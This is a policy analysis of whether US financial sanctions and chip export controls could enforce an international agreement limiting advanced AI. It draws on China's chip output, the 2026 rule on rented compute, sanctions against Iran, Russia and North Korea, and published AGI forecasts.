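| Cloud | Amazon, Microsoft and Google, over 60% of the market | United States and the companies | Alibaba, Tencent and Huawei |

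Washington can block some stages that take place entirely abroad. Under its foreign direct product rule, it claims authority over goods that foreign companies make with American technology. TSMC uses machines from American companies such as Applied Materials. Edward Fishman, a former State Department sanctions official, explains in *How are the US and China weaponising the global economy?* (Diggle and Bartholomew, 2025) that Washington used the rule against Huawei by telling TSMC it could buy American machines or sell chips to Huawei, but not both, and that TSMC gave up Huawei. Secondary sanctions give the bank in Istanbul a similar choice.

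### How the two chokepoints compare

The United States and its allies control a larger share of compute than of finance, and a target would probably need longer to replace lost access to compute than to finance.

| | Finance | Compute |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled share | 22% of a country's foreign finance for the United States alone, 78% with allies (2019 averages) | Probably over 95% of new AI compute for the United States and its allies together |
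| Ease of substitution | Home banks, other currencies and gold can replace part of it | Older chips and open-weight models can replace part of it |
| Speed of effect | Days | Minutes to days for models and rented compute, a year or more for an embargo on chips |
| Visibility of use | Banks see who pays whom, but often not what for | Large data centres are hard to hide, but smuggled chips and disguised tenants are not |
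| Need for allies | Moderate, because foreign banks often obey even when their governments object | High, because allied companies make parts that nobody else can |
| Time to build an alternative | China launched CIPS in 2015 and now settles about 30% of its trade in renminbi | China probably can't match the best chips before the 2030s |

According to Clayton and colleagues' formula, the controlled share of compute is in the range where power rises fastest as the share grows. For a country such as Brazil or Indonesia, the share is effectively even higher, because Chinese companies want nearly all of Huawei's chips. But finance has much wider reach, since almost every firm that trades abroad needs a bank and only some need much compute.

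Smuggling shows that chips can be hard to track. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that the computing power smuggled into China by the end of 2025 equaled that of 290,000 to 1.6 million Nvidia H100 chips. The median estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of China's total compute. China also recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China.

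### What the controls have done to China

US restrictions on selling advanced chips and chipmaking tools to China began in October 2022, so there are now four years of evidence on their effects. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make about 1.5 million AI chips in 2026 and Nvidia 5.9 million. The average Huawei chip has the computing power of about 0.6 Nvidia H100s, and the average Nvidia chip about 3.9. Huawei's output would therefore equal 880,000 H100s, less than 4% of Nvidia's 23 million.

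Even that output depends on foreign parts. Chinese firms stockpiled more than 10 million stacks of foreign HBM before an American ban took effect in December 2024, and Epoch expects the stock to run out this year. Only about 240,000 of Huawei's 1.5 million chips will use Chinese HBM, which is close to bepresearch's estimate of what domestic supply can support. Half of the 1.5 million will use slower memory that suits fewer tasks. With Chinese HBM alone, Huawei's output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. If Huawei smuggled in ten times as much HBM as it could get at home in 2028, at a cost of more than $40 billion, its output would still reach only 11% of Nvidia's.

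Memory is the tightest limit because China has made more progress in manufacturing processors than memory. The chip research firm SemiAnalysis forecast that SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, could process 60,000 advanced wafers a month in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027, enough for millions of Huawei chips. But without EUV machines, SMIC can't pack transistors as densely as TSMC can. Epoch expects Huawei's chips to stay three to four years behind Nvidia's until at least 2030.

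Chinese models are much closer to the frontier than Chinese chips are. They may trail it by up to nine months, according to *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026). The difference in chip output would suggest a longer delay. DeepSeek matched GPT-4 after about 21 months at a tenth of the cost, and at that pace a developer with a twenty-fifth of the compute would need almost two and a half years to catch up.

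Chinese developers have kept the gap smaller partly by getting compute and knowledge from elsewhere. They use smuggled Nvidia chips, rent others in foreign data centres, and train their models on answers from stronger American ones, a technique called distillation. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* argues that China could pool enough chips for at least one laboratory to keep up, even with far fewer in total than America, but that this is likely to get harder as the largest models come to need millions of chips. Epoch estimates that Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has only 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest.

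### The rule on rented chips

Until November 2026, a Chinese company could use Nvidia chips in Malaysia that it couldn't legally import. A Commerce Department rule that took effect on 19 November is meant to stop this. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains the details. (The BIS in the title is the department's Bureau of Industry and Security, not the Bank for International Settlements.)

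A seller now needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" compute to companies with headquarters or a parent in China, Macau or any other country under an American arms embargo. The rule defines "significant" as more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that combines a chip's speed with the length of the numbers it handles. That is about 760 H100s, less than 1% of CSIS's figure of roughly 100,000 chips for a leading American training run a few years ago.

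Several provisions make the limit harder to avoid:

- Data centres that share work over a network count as one, so an operator can't split a large Chinese customer between linked buildings.
- The rule covers chips that are already abroad if their owner later passes them on or changes their use.
- Data centres that already serve Chinese companies above the limit have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence or face restrictions on future supplies.
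- New shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand need a licence, with an exception for American-owned customers.

A Chinese company could still rent a few hundred chips in each of many unconnected data centres. That might work for running a finished model, since each user's request can go to a different data centre. Training one large model would be much harder, because the chips have to exchange results constantly.

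The Business Times reports that the Chinese developer Moonshot expects the time between its major models to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas compute. Its rival Z.AI missed a November target for a model with about 3 trillion parameters, and the new rule could delay the release into 2027. The rule was a week old at the time, and these accounts, which come from unnamed people, mostly describe what the companies expect. One source partly blamed Z.AI's existing delay on American developers' defences against distillation. The same week, Z.AI released a smaller model that it says performs as well as models three or four times the size.

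The coming year will test the controls better than the last four did. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future* describes the American government and American developers acting at the same time against methods that Chinese companies had long relied on. If Chinese models still stay within nine months of the leaders, compute is a weaker chokepoint than the chip figures suggest.

### Slower now, more independent later

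Clayton and colleagues used language models to read companies' earnings calls and analysts' reports for signs of economic pressure. They found that Chinese firms responded to the chip controls with more domestic research and development, while Western firms mostly reported obeying them. The method picks up what firms say they are doing, so it can't show whether the research will succeed.

Sales figures also suggest that the controls have helped Chinese chipmakers. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* reports that Huawei expects its AI chip revenue to rise from $7.5 billion in 2025 to about $12 billion in 2026, with large orders from Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent, as Nvidia's share of the Chinese market collapses. Before the controls, those companies had little reason to buy Huawei's chips, which are worse than Nvidia's.

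More customers could eventually make Huawei's chips better. When DeepSeek tried to train a model on them, Huawei sent engineers to help, but the training run still couldn't be completed, and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia. Huawei can learn from each such failure what to fix in its software. Epoch expects this feedback to speed up Huawei's progress if it takes hold, though for now the software is years behind Nvidia's. China might also find a way around the problem. CSIS notes that Chinese carmakers came to lead in electric vehicles without ever mastering petrol engines.

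Some go further and say that scarcity of compute has made Chinese developers more inventive. IAPS replies that if having less compute were an advantage, governments would put tariffs on AI chips and companies would sell theirs. Instead, governments negotiate for chips, and companies spend enormous sums on them. Efficient methods are also worth more to a developer with many chips than to one with few.

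The two effects probably come at different times. In an optimistic case for China, where memory factories expand very fast, Epoch calculates that Huawei could make 12–18 million H100-equivalents in 2030, up from around 1 million in 2028. Nvidia might make nearly 100 million in 2028. If Nvidia makes 200 million in 2030, Huawei's output would be 6–9% of that. A dominant power loses the most leverage when a growing alternative is in this range, so the controls could weaken noticeably around 2030 even though Nvidia would still be far ahead.

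Washington has argued over whether to deny chips to China or keep it dependent on American ones. Fishman describes a group in the Trump administration that wanted to sell, because the United States could later threaten to cut off a customer that relied on its chips. The objection is that China would use the chips in the meantime. IFP adds that while chips are scarce, the United States gives up more computing power with each H200 (an older Nvidia chip) it exports than China gains, because the same factories could make newer chips for American buyers. That loss would shrink if the shortage ended.

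### Who holds the power?

Washington has the most legal control over compute, because Nvidia and the largest cloud companies are American and the foreign direct product rule reaches many foreign companies. But it needs allied governments more than it does in finance. Fishman points out that American sanctions caused a deep recession in Iran after 2018 even though European governments opposed them. If the Dutch government let ASML sell EUV machines to China, no American bank could easily undo the damage. The research firm Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* also argues that only a coalition can match the size of China's protected home market and its factories.

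Taiwan is the most important partner and the most exposed. If China took the island and TSMC's factories survived, Beijing would control the fabrication chokepoint. More likely, a war would stop production for everyone. Bloomberg Economics estimates that a war between the United States and China over Taiwan would cost the world $10.6 trillion in its first year, or 9.6% of GDP (reported in Insurance Journal, 2026). Epoch estimates that China's economy is 2.7 times as exposed to chip supply shocks as America's, which gives Beijing a reason for caution.

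Private companies own most AI supercomputers, and *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) finds that the share belonging to governments and universities has shrunk. Banks carry out financial sanctions but usually have no stake in the target's business, whereas a cloud company may sell AI services that compete with those of the customer it has to cut off, or may badly want the customer's payments. Epoch AI notes that the largest cloud companies also offer models from developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic, so one company can often withdraw access to both the chips and the model.

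American AI companies can act without a government order. OpenAI and Anthropic introduced defences against distillation to protect their own products, and The Business Times reports that these defences have already slowed a Chinese rival. The defences are therefore part of American power over AI, but the US government can't count on the companies to use that power when their interests differ from its own.

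Ownership could become even more concentrated. Epoch AI finds that the leading developers don't yet use most of the world's AI compute, but that their share may grow substantially within a few years. A government enforcing a rule would then have fewer companies to watch, but each would have more bargaining power against it.

Foreign data centre operators behave more like the banks. They need American chips for their next expansion, so a threat to future supplies can change what they do with the chips they have. The Business Times reports that Malaysia plans to warn its data centres about companies on American blacklists.

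### Using both tools together

The United States has already used chips to enforce financial sanctions. ZTE, a Chinese maker of telecoms equipment, broke American sanctions by reselling American equipment to Iran, and then broke its settlement with the American government. In 2018 the Commerce Department barred American companies from supplying it. ZTE needed chips from Qualcomm and had few in stock, so it stopped production within weeks. Donald Trump lifted the ban after Xi Jinping asked him to, so control of a chokepoint gives a government leverage only while it is willing to use it.

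Finance can support chip rules in the same way. A smuggler has to pay for the chips, and the payment can reveal a buyer whom the shipping papers don't name. Clayton and colleagues mention that Washington pressed HSBC to disclose transactions linked to Huawei. The Treasury can also threaten the smuggler's banks with secondary sanctions.

Suppose a data centre in Johor earns an extra $60 million a year from a Chinese tenant. If losing access to new American chips would cost it $40 million a year and losing its dollar accounts would cost it $30 million, neither threat alone would make it give up that income. Losing both would cost it $70 million, so it would do better to drop the tenant.

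The government now combines control of compute with control of finance. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026), the Treasury, which runs financial sanctions, and the National Security Council wrote and directed the November rule on rented compute.

The United States can also use chip sales to get other countries to cooperate on finance. Ereli describes how it combined chip sales to Gulf states in 2025 with security guarantees, investment commitments and political alignment. Girishankar proposes going further by making dollar payment a condition of chip licences. The Emirates want American chips and are a financial centre, so Washington could ask them to close sanctioned firms' accounts in return for chips, which would make financial sanctions on other countries work better.

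### China's chokepoint in rare earths

China can retaliate with its control of rare earths, metals used in the strong magnets in cars, weapons and industrial machines. The ores are fairly common, but China does around 90% of the refining, according to Fishman. When Trump raised tariffs in April 2025, China restricted rare earth exports, and within weeks several American factories, including a Ford plant, had to stop work. The Trump administration then looked for a way to back down.

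Fishman concludes that China now has the advantage if an economic conflict escalates, and worries that it could threaten a full embargo to keep the United States from defending Taiwan. This may overstate China's leverage. The two governments agreed in late 2025 to pause China's export controls for a year, and a year later Washington still issued its rule on rented chips.

China may acquire further chokepoints in less advanced electronics that AI servers need, such as circuit boards and older kinds of chips. *Chained to China* (2025), from the USCC, a commission that advises Congress, notes that products from many countries contain Chinese circuit boards. It also warns that China's rapid expansion in older kinds of chips could drive competitors out of business.

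Fishman thinks the United States and its allies would need three to five years to build substantial alternatives to Chinese rare earths. The American government has bought a stake of about 15% in MP Materials, which runs the country's main rare-earth mine, and has guaranteed it minimum prices. On Fishman's estimate, American dependence would start to ease between 2028 and 2030, about when China's own chip output might begin to matter. Until then, Beijing can answer a financial sanction with a rare-earth embargo as easily as it can answer a ban on chips, so its control of rare earths limits the dollar's leverage too.

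## Would a financial cut-off stop a violator of an AI agreement?

A financial cut-off could probably stop a private company from breaking an AI agreement, and the threat of one might restrain a government that wanted only a modest commercial advantage. It probably wouldn't stop a government that believed advanced AI would decide its future. Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme after years of sanctions, but sanctions did not stop Russia and North Korea from continuing the programmes they cared about most. A dollar cut-off would not work against the United States if it were the violator.

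### Deterring, slowing and stopping

A penalty can deter a breach, make it more expensive, or make it impossible. Suppose a government plans to spend $10 billion on a forbidden data centre. The threat of sanctions might persuade it to drop the plan. If it goes ahead but has to buy from smugglers at 30% above the market price, its money buys 23% less equipment, which slows the project. To stop the project completely, other countries must withhold something the government can't get at any price. Withholding money rarely does this, because a state can tax its citizens and pay its own firms in its own currency.

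Edward Fishman, a former American sanctions official, told Diggle and Bartholomew that the United States can push almost any country into a recession but is much worse at turning economic pain into political change. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, he argued that sanctions should aim to weaken Russia, since they were unlikely to change Vladimir Putin's mind. He thinks they have weakened it.

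The frequent use of sanctions is poor evidence that they deter anyone. In *Indirect Geoeconomic Influence*, Gurney, Fu and colleagues (2026) summarise the political scientist Daniel Drezner's explanation that governments in hostile relationships have reasons to impose sanctions whether or not they expect the sanctions to work.

### When does the threat outweigh the gain?

A government that is tempted to cheat can compare what it expects to lose with what it expects to gain. Let *L* be the total cost of a cut-off and *p* the chance that other members discover the breach and impose one. Let *G* be the value of success and *s* the chance of achieving it. The threat deters only if

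*p* × *L* > *s* × *G*

In the earlier worked example, losing 95% of its foreign finance cost a country 3.3% of its income a year. At that rate, a three-year cut-off would cost a country with a national income of $500 billion about $50 billion. The other numbers below are illustrative.

| | Modest commercial gain | Gain the government thinks decisive |
|---|---|---|
| Value of success (*G*) | $10 billion | $5 trillion |
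| Chance of success (*s*) | 80% | 10% |
| Expected gain | $8 billion | $500 billion |
| Cost of a three-year cut-off (*L*) | $50 billion | $50 billion |
| Chance of discovery and punishment (*p*) | 30% | 30% |
| Expected loss | $15 billion | $15 billion |
| Does the threat deter? | Yes | No |

Better inspections wouldn't make the threat in the last column work, because even certain punishment would cost the violator only $50 billion. With a 30% chance of punishment, the cut-off would have to cost $1.7 trillion, more than three years of national income, to deter a violation. At $50 billion, it would deter only a government that puts its chance of success below 0.3%.

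A possible cut-off also deters cheating only to the extent that complying would make it less likely. Suppose the government in the table thinks there is a 20% chance that Washington will cut it off even if it obeys the agreement, perhaps over another dispute. Cheating then raises the risk by only ten percentage points, and the expected loss from cheating falls to $5 billion. That is less than the $8 billion gain, so even the modest breach is now worthwhile for the government.

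Fear of AI itself could deter violations more than sanctions would. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that if political leaders understood how dangerous a race to superintelligence would be for everyone, a treaty would probably need little enforcement. The expected gain in the inequality would then shrink or turn negative. If a government thought losing control of the AI would be ten times as bad as success would be good, a one-in-eleven chance of losing control would cancel the expected gain.

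Leaders who fear a rival may not reason this way. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) warns that officials could accept a double-digit risk of losing control if falling behind seemed worse, and recalls the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red". A government that suspects others of cheating also has more to gain from breaking the agreement itself, because success would protect it from them.

### What sanctions did to programmes that came first

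The closest precedents are a war and two nuclear programmes that governments put ahead of their economies. The growth figures below are only a rough measure of the effect of financial cut-offs, because war spending, oil prices and unreliable statistics also affect them.

| Programme | Main measures | Economic damage | What happened to the programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iran, 2006–2015 | UN sanctions, pressure on foreign banks, and an oil embargo and expulsion from Swift in 2012 | Economy shrank by about 7% in 2012, on estimates at the time | Grew until 2013, then shrank under a deal in 2015 |
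| Iran, 2018–2025 | American sanctions on banks and oil | Another deep recession | Grew until Israel and the United States bombed it |
| Russia, 2014–2021 | Big banks and energy firms lost access to Western capital markets | Economy shrank by 2% in 2015, partly because oil prices fell | Russia kept Crimea |
| Russia, since 2022 | Frozen reserves, bank bans, export controls and an oil price cap | Economy shrank by a little over 1% in 2022, then grew by about 4% in both 2023 and 2024 | The war continues |
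| North Korea, since 2006 | UN arms sanctions, then bans on most exports in 2016 and 2017 | Economy shrank by 3.5% in 2017 and 4.1% in 2018, according to South Korea's central bank | Six nuclear tests by 2017, and it keeps its weapons |

Iran is the best case for financial pressure. Stuart Levey, a US Treasury official, visited foreign banks and showed them declassified intelligence on how Iran used them to pay for its nuclear programme. According to Fishman, about nine in ten banks could be persuaded to drop Iran to protect their reputations, and Levey could threaten the rest with losing their dollar accounts. Washington later made banks in China, India and Turkey hold payments for Iranian oil in accounts that Iran couldn't freely use.

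The nuclear programme still grew, from a few hundred centrifuges in 2006 to about 19,000 in 2013. It shrank only after Hassan Rouhani won the presidency that year on a promise to trade nuclear limits for relief from sanctions. Fishman gives sanctions much of the credit but admits that luck played a part, because the hardline president reached his term limit during the recession. The demand on Iran was also limited, since the 2015 deal left it with about 5,000 working centrifuges.

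Donald Trump withdrew from the Iran nuclear deal in 2018, although inspectors had repeatedly confirmed that Iran was complying, and also demanded concessions on missiles and allied militias. European governments created a payment channel called INSTEX to keep trade going, but it completed only one transaction. Iran fell back into recession and then enriched uranium to 60%, close to weapons grade. The renewed sanctions did the economic harm Washington intended, but Iran learned from them that compliance didn't guarantee relief.

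In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) reports that the attacks destroyed or badly damaged all but one of the country's enrichment plants. Iran has since kept International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspectors out of the bombed sites, and the agency doesn't know exactly where the remaining plant is or whether it contains nuclear material.

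A second war began in February 2026. A preliminary peace deal in June left the nuclear dispute open (Al-Monitor, *UN says Iran nuclear pledge needs 'very strong' verification*, 2026). In September the IAEA's board reported Iran to the UN Security Council for the first time in 20 years (Murphy, *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*, 2026), but the UN committee responsible for the sanctions was paralysed (Kossaify, *UN sanctions committee paralyzed as nuclear watchdog refers Iran to Security Council*, 2026). In December Iran was still rejecting a 3% ceiling on enrichment, according to its state broadcaster (PressTV, *Iran mission rejects arbitrary caps on ‘inalienable’ right to enrichment*, 2026). After twenty years of sanctions and two wars, Iran's nuclear programme is badly damaged and the dispute about it is unresolved.

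After the sanctions of 2014, Russia built up its own payment system and connected to Chinese ones, which Clayton and colleagues think helps explain why the financial sanctions of 2022 had a rather muted effect. Their estimates for 2019 imply that losing all the finance and goods supplied by the United States and its allies would cost Russia only about 1.5% of its income. Russia invaded Ukraine despite threats of severe sanctions, and kept fighting after the United States and its allies froze about $300 billion of its reserves. They also barred their shippers and insurers from handling Russian oil sold above a set price, but Fishman says Russia replaced their tankers and insurance within six to twelve months.

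Russia is finding the war harder to pay for. *Venäjän kasvu hidastuu, valtiontalous jatkuu alijäämäisenä* (2026), from the Bank of Finland's research institute BOFIT, reports slowing growth and a continuing budget deficit. Belkin (2026), in *Butter melted down into guns*, describes another round of cuts to social spending, and Kolyandr (2026), in *Russia's 2027 Budget*, doubts that even the new plan will hold. But Russia still has money to spend. Its military budget exceeds $200 billion according to both *Russia Plans Record $202 Billion War Budget for 2027*, from UNITED24 Media, an outlet linked to the Ukrainian government, and *Russia's $208 Billion Military Budget* (2026), from the Renaissance Europe Institute, an advocacy group. The institute puts military spending at 44% of the whole budget. Kolyandr (2026), in *Russlands Kriegswirtschaft*, concludes that the sanctions are having an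 effect but that Russia could finance the war for years if it is willing to keep mortgaging its future.

Financial cut-offs did not stop North Korea, which had little left to lose. In 2005 the US Treasury accused a small bank in Macau, Banco Delta Asia, of laundering North Korean money. Macau's authorities froze about $25 million, and other banks dropped their North Korean customers. A year later North Korea tested its first nuclear weapon. The much harsher UN sanctions of 2016 and 2017 cut its exports to a fraction of their former value, but it had found other income. *Superintelligence Strategy* notes that the country has stolen billions of dollars through hacking and cryptocurrency theft.

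These cases make sanctions look weaker than they are, because they all involve governments that had already defied a threat. Clayton and colleagues point out that nobody carries out the most powerful threats, because the targets comply. Still, a government that regarded advanced AI as vital to its survival would be more like these three than like a bank deciding whether to keep a customer.

### How an AI project differs

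Breaking an AI agreement can be much faster and cheaper than building a bomb. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), would ban any training run that uses more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. A thousand Nvidia H100 chips running at 40% of their maximum speed would reach that limit in about a month. At the March 2026 rent of $2.35 an hour per chip, the run would cost around $1.6 million. Banks would be unlikely to notice a payment of that size, and the run would be over before sanctions had much effect. A run a thousand times larger would cost $1.6 billion and involve far more payments that could be blocked.

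Delay also helps a violator more than it helped Iran. Scher and colleagues cite research finding that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by about two-thirds each year. Seven years passed between the first UN sanctions on Iran's nuclear programme and Rouhani's election, and in that time the trend would cut the required computation by a factor of about 2,000. The draft therefore also bans research into better algorithms, but a government that breaks the limit on training may well break that ban.

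It is also harder to trade sanctions relief for AI disarmament. Inspectors could count the centrifuges Iran dismantled and weigh the uranium it shipped abroad, but they would struggle to verify that a government had given up a trained model, because it could keep a copy on a hard drive.

Other differences make an AI project more vulnerable than a nuclear weapons program. Chips go out of date within a few years, whereas a warhead lasts for decades, so a developer that can't get new chips soon falls behind. Many AI projects also need paying customers, which a weapons program doesn't, so a cut-off that closes foreign markets removes part of the gain from a breach.

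A state under heavy sanctions can raise enough money for a very large AI project, so its main obstacle is finding someone to sell it the chips. At $30,000 a chip, $202 billion from Russia's budget would buy 6.7 million AI chips, more than the 5.9 million that Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make in 2026.

### What each violator would need from abroad

Sanctions can block only what a violator buys from, sells to or borrows from others.

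| Violator | Main foreign purchases | Usual currency |
|---|---|---|
| Large state with its own chips and banks | Korean memory, parts for Dutch chipmaking machines, smuggled Nvidia chips | Dollars for memory, euros for the machines, anything the smuggler accepts |
| Middle-sized state that imports or rents compute | Nvidia servers, cloud services, turbines and transformers | Mostly dollars, with some euros, yen and local currency |
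| Private firm | Chips or cloud services, investment, insurance | Mostly dollars |
| United States | Chips made in Taiwan, Korean memory | Dollars, which it issues |

China is the obvious example of a large state with its own chips and banks. It can pay Huawei, its power companies and its engineers in renminbi. Clayton and colleagues estimate that a full financial cut-off would cost it 0.1% of national income, which is roughly $20 billion a year. That would hardly deter a government set on competing with American companies that planned to invest $650 billion in 2026. Freezing China's reserves would hurt more, but it would also hurt Western exporters and investors, and China could respond by withholding rare earths. Beijing may therefore doubt the threat, which would lower *p* as well.

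Middle-sized states differ widely in their exposure. By the same estimates, a full financial cut-off would cost the United Arab Emirates about 4.7% of its income, Mexico 1.6% and Saudi Arabia 0.6%. For the example country with an income of $500 billion, a loss of 0.6% a year would reduce the expected penalty from $15 billion to less than $3 billion. Even the modest $8 billion breach would then be worth the risk. For a country like Saudi Arabia, the threat to stop chip deliveries probably matters more than the threat to its banks, while the Emirates have good reason to fear both.

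Private firms are the easiest target. A start-up that loses its bank, its cloud provider and its investors usually can't continue, however valuable it thinks the breakthrough would be. Fines are less reliable. If a firm is worth $1 billion and its founders see a 10% chance of making $50 billion, the expected gain is $5 billion, but a fine can take at most $1 billion. The threat of prison gives the people in charge more to lose. Binance, the largest cryptocurrency exchange, agreed in 2023 to pay about $4 billion for breaking sanctions and money-laundering rules, and its chief executive went to prison. Trump later pardoned him, so even this penalty depends on politics.

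The firm's home government can defeat all of these measures by giving the firm public money and state-owned computers. In Gurney and colleagues' model of economic influence, foreign pressure through a country's companies works until the government identifies it and starts pushing back. They have tested the model only in simulations, but an AI developer that its government regards as a national champion would fit the pattern.

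### When the United States breaks the agreement

Only American authorities can order banks in New York to close a dollar account, and they wouldn't give that order if Washington itself broke the agreement. Washington also wouldn't need to earn or borrow foreign money to pay its suppliers, because TSMC and the Korean memory makers accept dollars.

If the United States were the violator, other governments could sell their Treasuries or refuse to buy new ones. That would raise American borrowing costs, but the sellers would lose money on the bonds they sold, and the higher interest would fall on the whole federal budget while the AI project continued. The hardware supply is a better target. Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands could together stop most production of the best chips, but all three rely on the United States for their defence, and their factories use American tools. China could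 withhold rare earths, though it might be tempted to do that for its own reasons.

Other countries would find it harder to agree to financial penalties that could be used against them but never against the United States, which has the leading AI companies. If India or Brazil kept to the limits while the United States broke them, it would fall behind and have no comparable way to respond. Its government might reasonably sign only if some other penalty could be used against the United States.

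Each member could post a bond by depositing gold or foreign currency with a custodian outside its control, and forfeit the deposit if it broke the rules. A bond of $100 billion might restrain a government seeking a commercial advantage, but the earlier arithmetic applies here too, and no government would deposit trillions. *Superintelligence Strategy* mentions "joint off-switches", which would let several countries shut down an AI project together. These would work on American machines too, if Washington agreed to install them and couldn't remove them.

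American law would offer some protection against violations by American companies. The MIRI draft would require every member to punish forbidden research at home, so a company in California would face American courts. But a president and Congress that wanted to break the agreement could change the law.

### What proposed agreements say about penalties

The MIRI draft treats sanctions as an early step toward force. A member that suspects a breach notifies the other side, which has 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. If the dispute continues, the members can take it to an Executive Council, which would initially consist of the United States and China. The Council can call for an inspection, and the inspected country must grant access within 24 hours. If the Council finds a violation, it can demand extra monitoring, order the violator to give up hardware, "call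 for sanctions" or recommend "Protective Actions", which include sabotage, seizure of chips and military strikes.

The draft describes such actions as a last resort. Outside emergencies, members should first try trade restrictions or economic sanctions, asset freezes, visa bans and an appeal to the Security Council. But sanctions that take years to work are poorly suited to disputes that, under the draft, unfold over hours and days. A government that discovered a large training run a few weeks from completion could claim an emergency and skip these steps.

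The Council's inspections require consensus, so the United States and China could each block an inspection on their own soil. Each could still gather its own intelligence and take Protective Actions if it had credible evidence, which the Council would review. Against either of these leading powers, the draft therefore relies much more on the threat of sabotage or force than on any financial penalty. Its discussion of precedents includes Iran, where UN sanctions came before a cyberattack and, eventually, air strikes.

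*Superintelligence Strategy* puts even less weight on finance. It predicts that governments will deter one another by threatening to disable any AI project that seems likely to give a rival permanent dominance. Its example of an escalation ladder runs from espionage through covert sabotage and open cyberattacks to strikes on data centres and wider hostilities, with no financial step. It argues that countries will break treaties not backed by the threat of force. For chip smugglers, however, it proposes ordinary penalties such as fines, criminal charges and a ban on future shipments.

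A certification scheme that governance researchers proposed in 2023 would use trade restrictions instead of a financial cut-off. An International AI Organization would check whether each country regulated AI properly, much as the Financial Action Task Force checks how countries control money laundering. Members would ban imports of products that contain AI from uncertified countries, and ban chip sales to those countries. A country would have to write these bans into its laws to keep its own certificate, so a government that wanted to spare a violator would have to change the law.

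That scheme could put some pressure on the United States, because American developers want to sell in Europe and Asia. If half of a developer's $40 billion annual revenue came from members of the scheme, losing certification would put $20 billion of it at risk, whatever currency its customers used. The scheme is weaker against a government project that sells nothing, and its designers meant it for civilian AI. It could also collapse if a country with a very large market left and others followed.

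### Where finance reaches further than chip controls

Chip controls work at the point of sale. Once a violator has the chips, it can run them for years, but it still has to pay for the other things a large data centre needs, such as transformers, gas turbines, cooling equipment, spare parts and fibre-optic links. It usually needs loans too, and lenders want insurance. Nearly all the companies that provide these things need a bank, even if they never handle a chip.

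Suppose a developer in a country outside the agreement already has 50,000 advanced chips, so chip controls would not affect its plan to build a $3 billion power plant and data hall for them. It asks foreign banks for $2 billion. The banks insist on insurance, and the local insurer passes most of the risk to reinsurers in Munich, Zurich and London. If a reinsurer would earn $5 million a year from the policy and makes $1 billion a year in profit that depends on dollars, a 0.5% chance of losing its dollar accounts is enough to make it refuse. Without the policy, the banks won't lend, and the developer has to find $2 billion elsewhere.

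The strongest argument for keeping finance among the penalties in an AI agreement is that it can put pressure on a violator's suppliers. A threat to suppliers only has to outweigh the small profit each of them makes, even when no threat could outweigh what the developer hopes to gain. Levey used the same approach with Iran's banks. Investigators can also trace payments to find undeclared data centres and smuggled chips. Financial sanctions are easier to reverse than the destruction of a data centre, and members can lift them as quickly as they impose them to reward a violator that stops.

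A financial cut-off works best against projects that depend on private money. A government can lend to its own data centre and insure it, as Russia did when it replaced Western insurance for its tankers. This takes public money and delays the project, and a delay of six to twelve months may be long enough for inspectors to find the project or for the other members of the agreement to block its next delivery of chips.

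## Will the leverage still exist when enforcement matters most?

If AI becomes dangerous before 2030, most of today's financial leverage will probably still exist, but it may have too little time to work. If the danger comes in the 2040s, sanctions might have more time to work, but many governments would have found other ways to pay by then. Leverage from compute is stronger than financial leverage now and could fade sooner. These are judgements, because nobody can predict with much confidence when dangerous AI will arrive or when alternatives to the dollar will grow.

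### When would enforcement matter?

Forecasts made in 2026 of when advanced AI will arrive range from the following year to the middle of the century, partly because they describe different events. Some concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), which loosely means AI that matches people across most mental work. Forecasts by Shane Legg and Demis Hassabis, who co-founded the laboratory that became Google DeepMind, appear in The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"* and Kanchwala (2026), *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*.

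The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel interviewed Ege Erdil and Daniel Kokotajlo, two researchers who disagree about the pace, in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026). He gave his own forecast in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026). *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises the views of Christiano, an AI safety researcher. The broadest survey is the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). Superforecasters are people with strong records of predicting world events.

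| Forecaster | Event | Forecast | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano | Superintelligence that could overthrow the government, if nobody slows down | 1 in 3 within a year | Mowshowitz |
| Kokotajlo | An explosive advance that makes AI more competent than any human expert | Over 50% before 2029 | Patel |
| Erdil | The same | About 20% before 2029 | Patel |
| Legg | AI that can do the mental tasks most people typically do | 50% by 2028 | The Decoder |
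| Hassabis | AI with the full range of human mental abilities | 2028 or 2029 | Kanchwala |
| Patel | AI at least as good as the best experts in every field | By 2030 | Patel |
| Legg | AI capable of exceptional achievements, such as new scientific theories | Three to six years after the simpler kind | The Decoder |
| Erdil | Full automation | Median of 2040 | Patel |
| Superforecasters | AI that beats 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost | Median of 2047 | Forecasting Research Institute |
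| AI experts | The same | Median of 2050 | Forecasting Research Institute |

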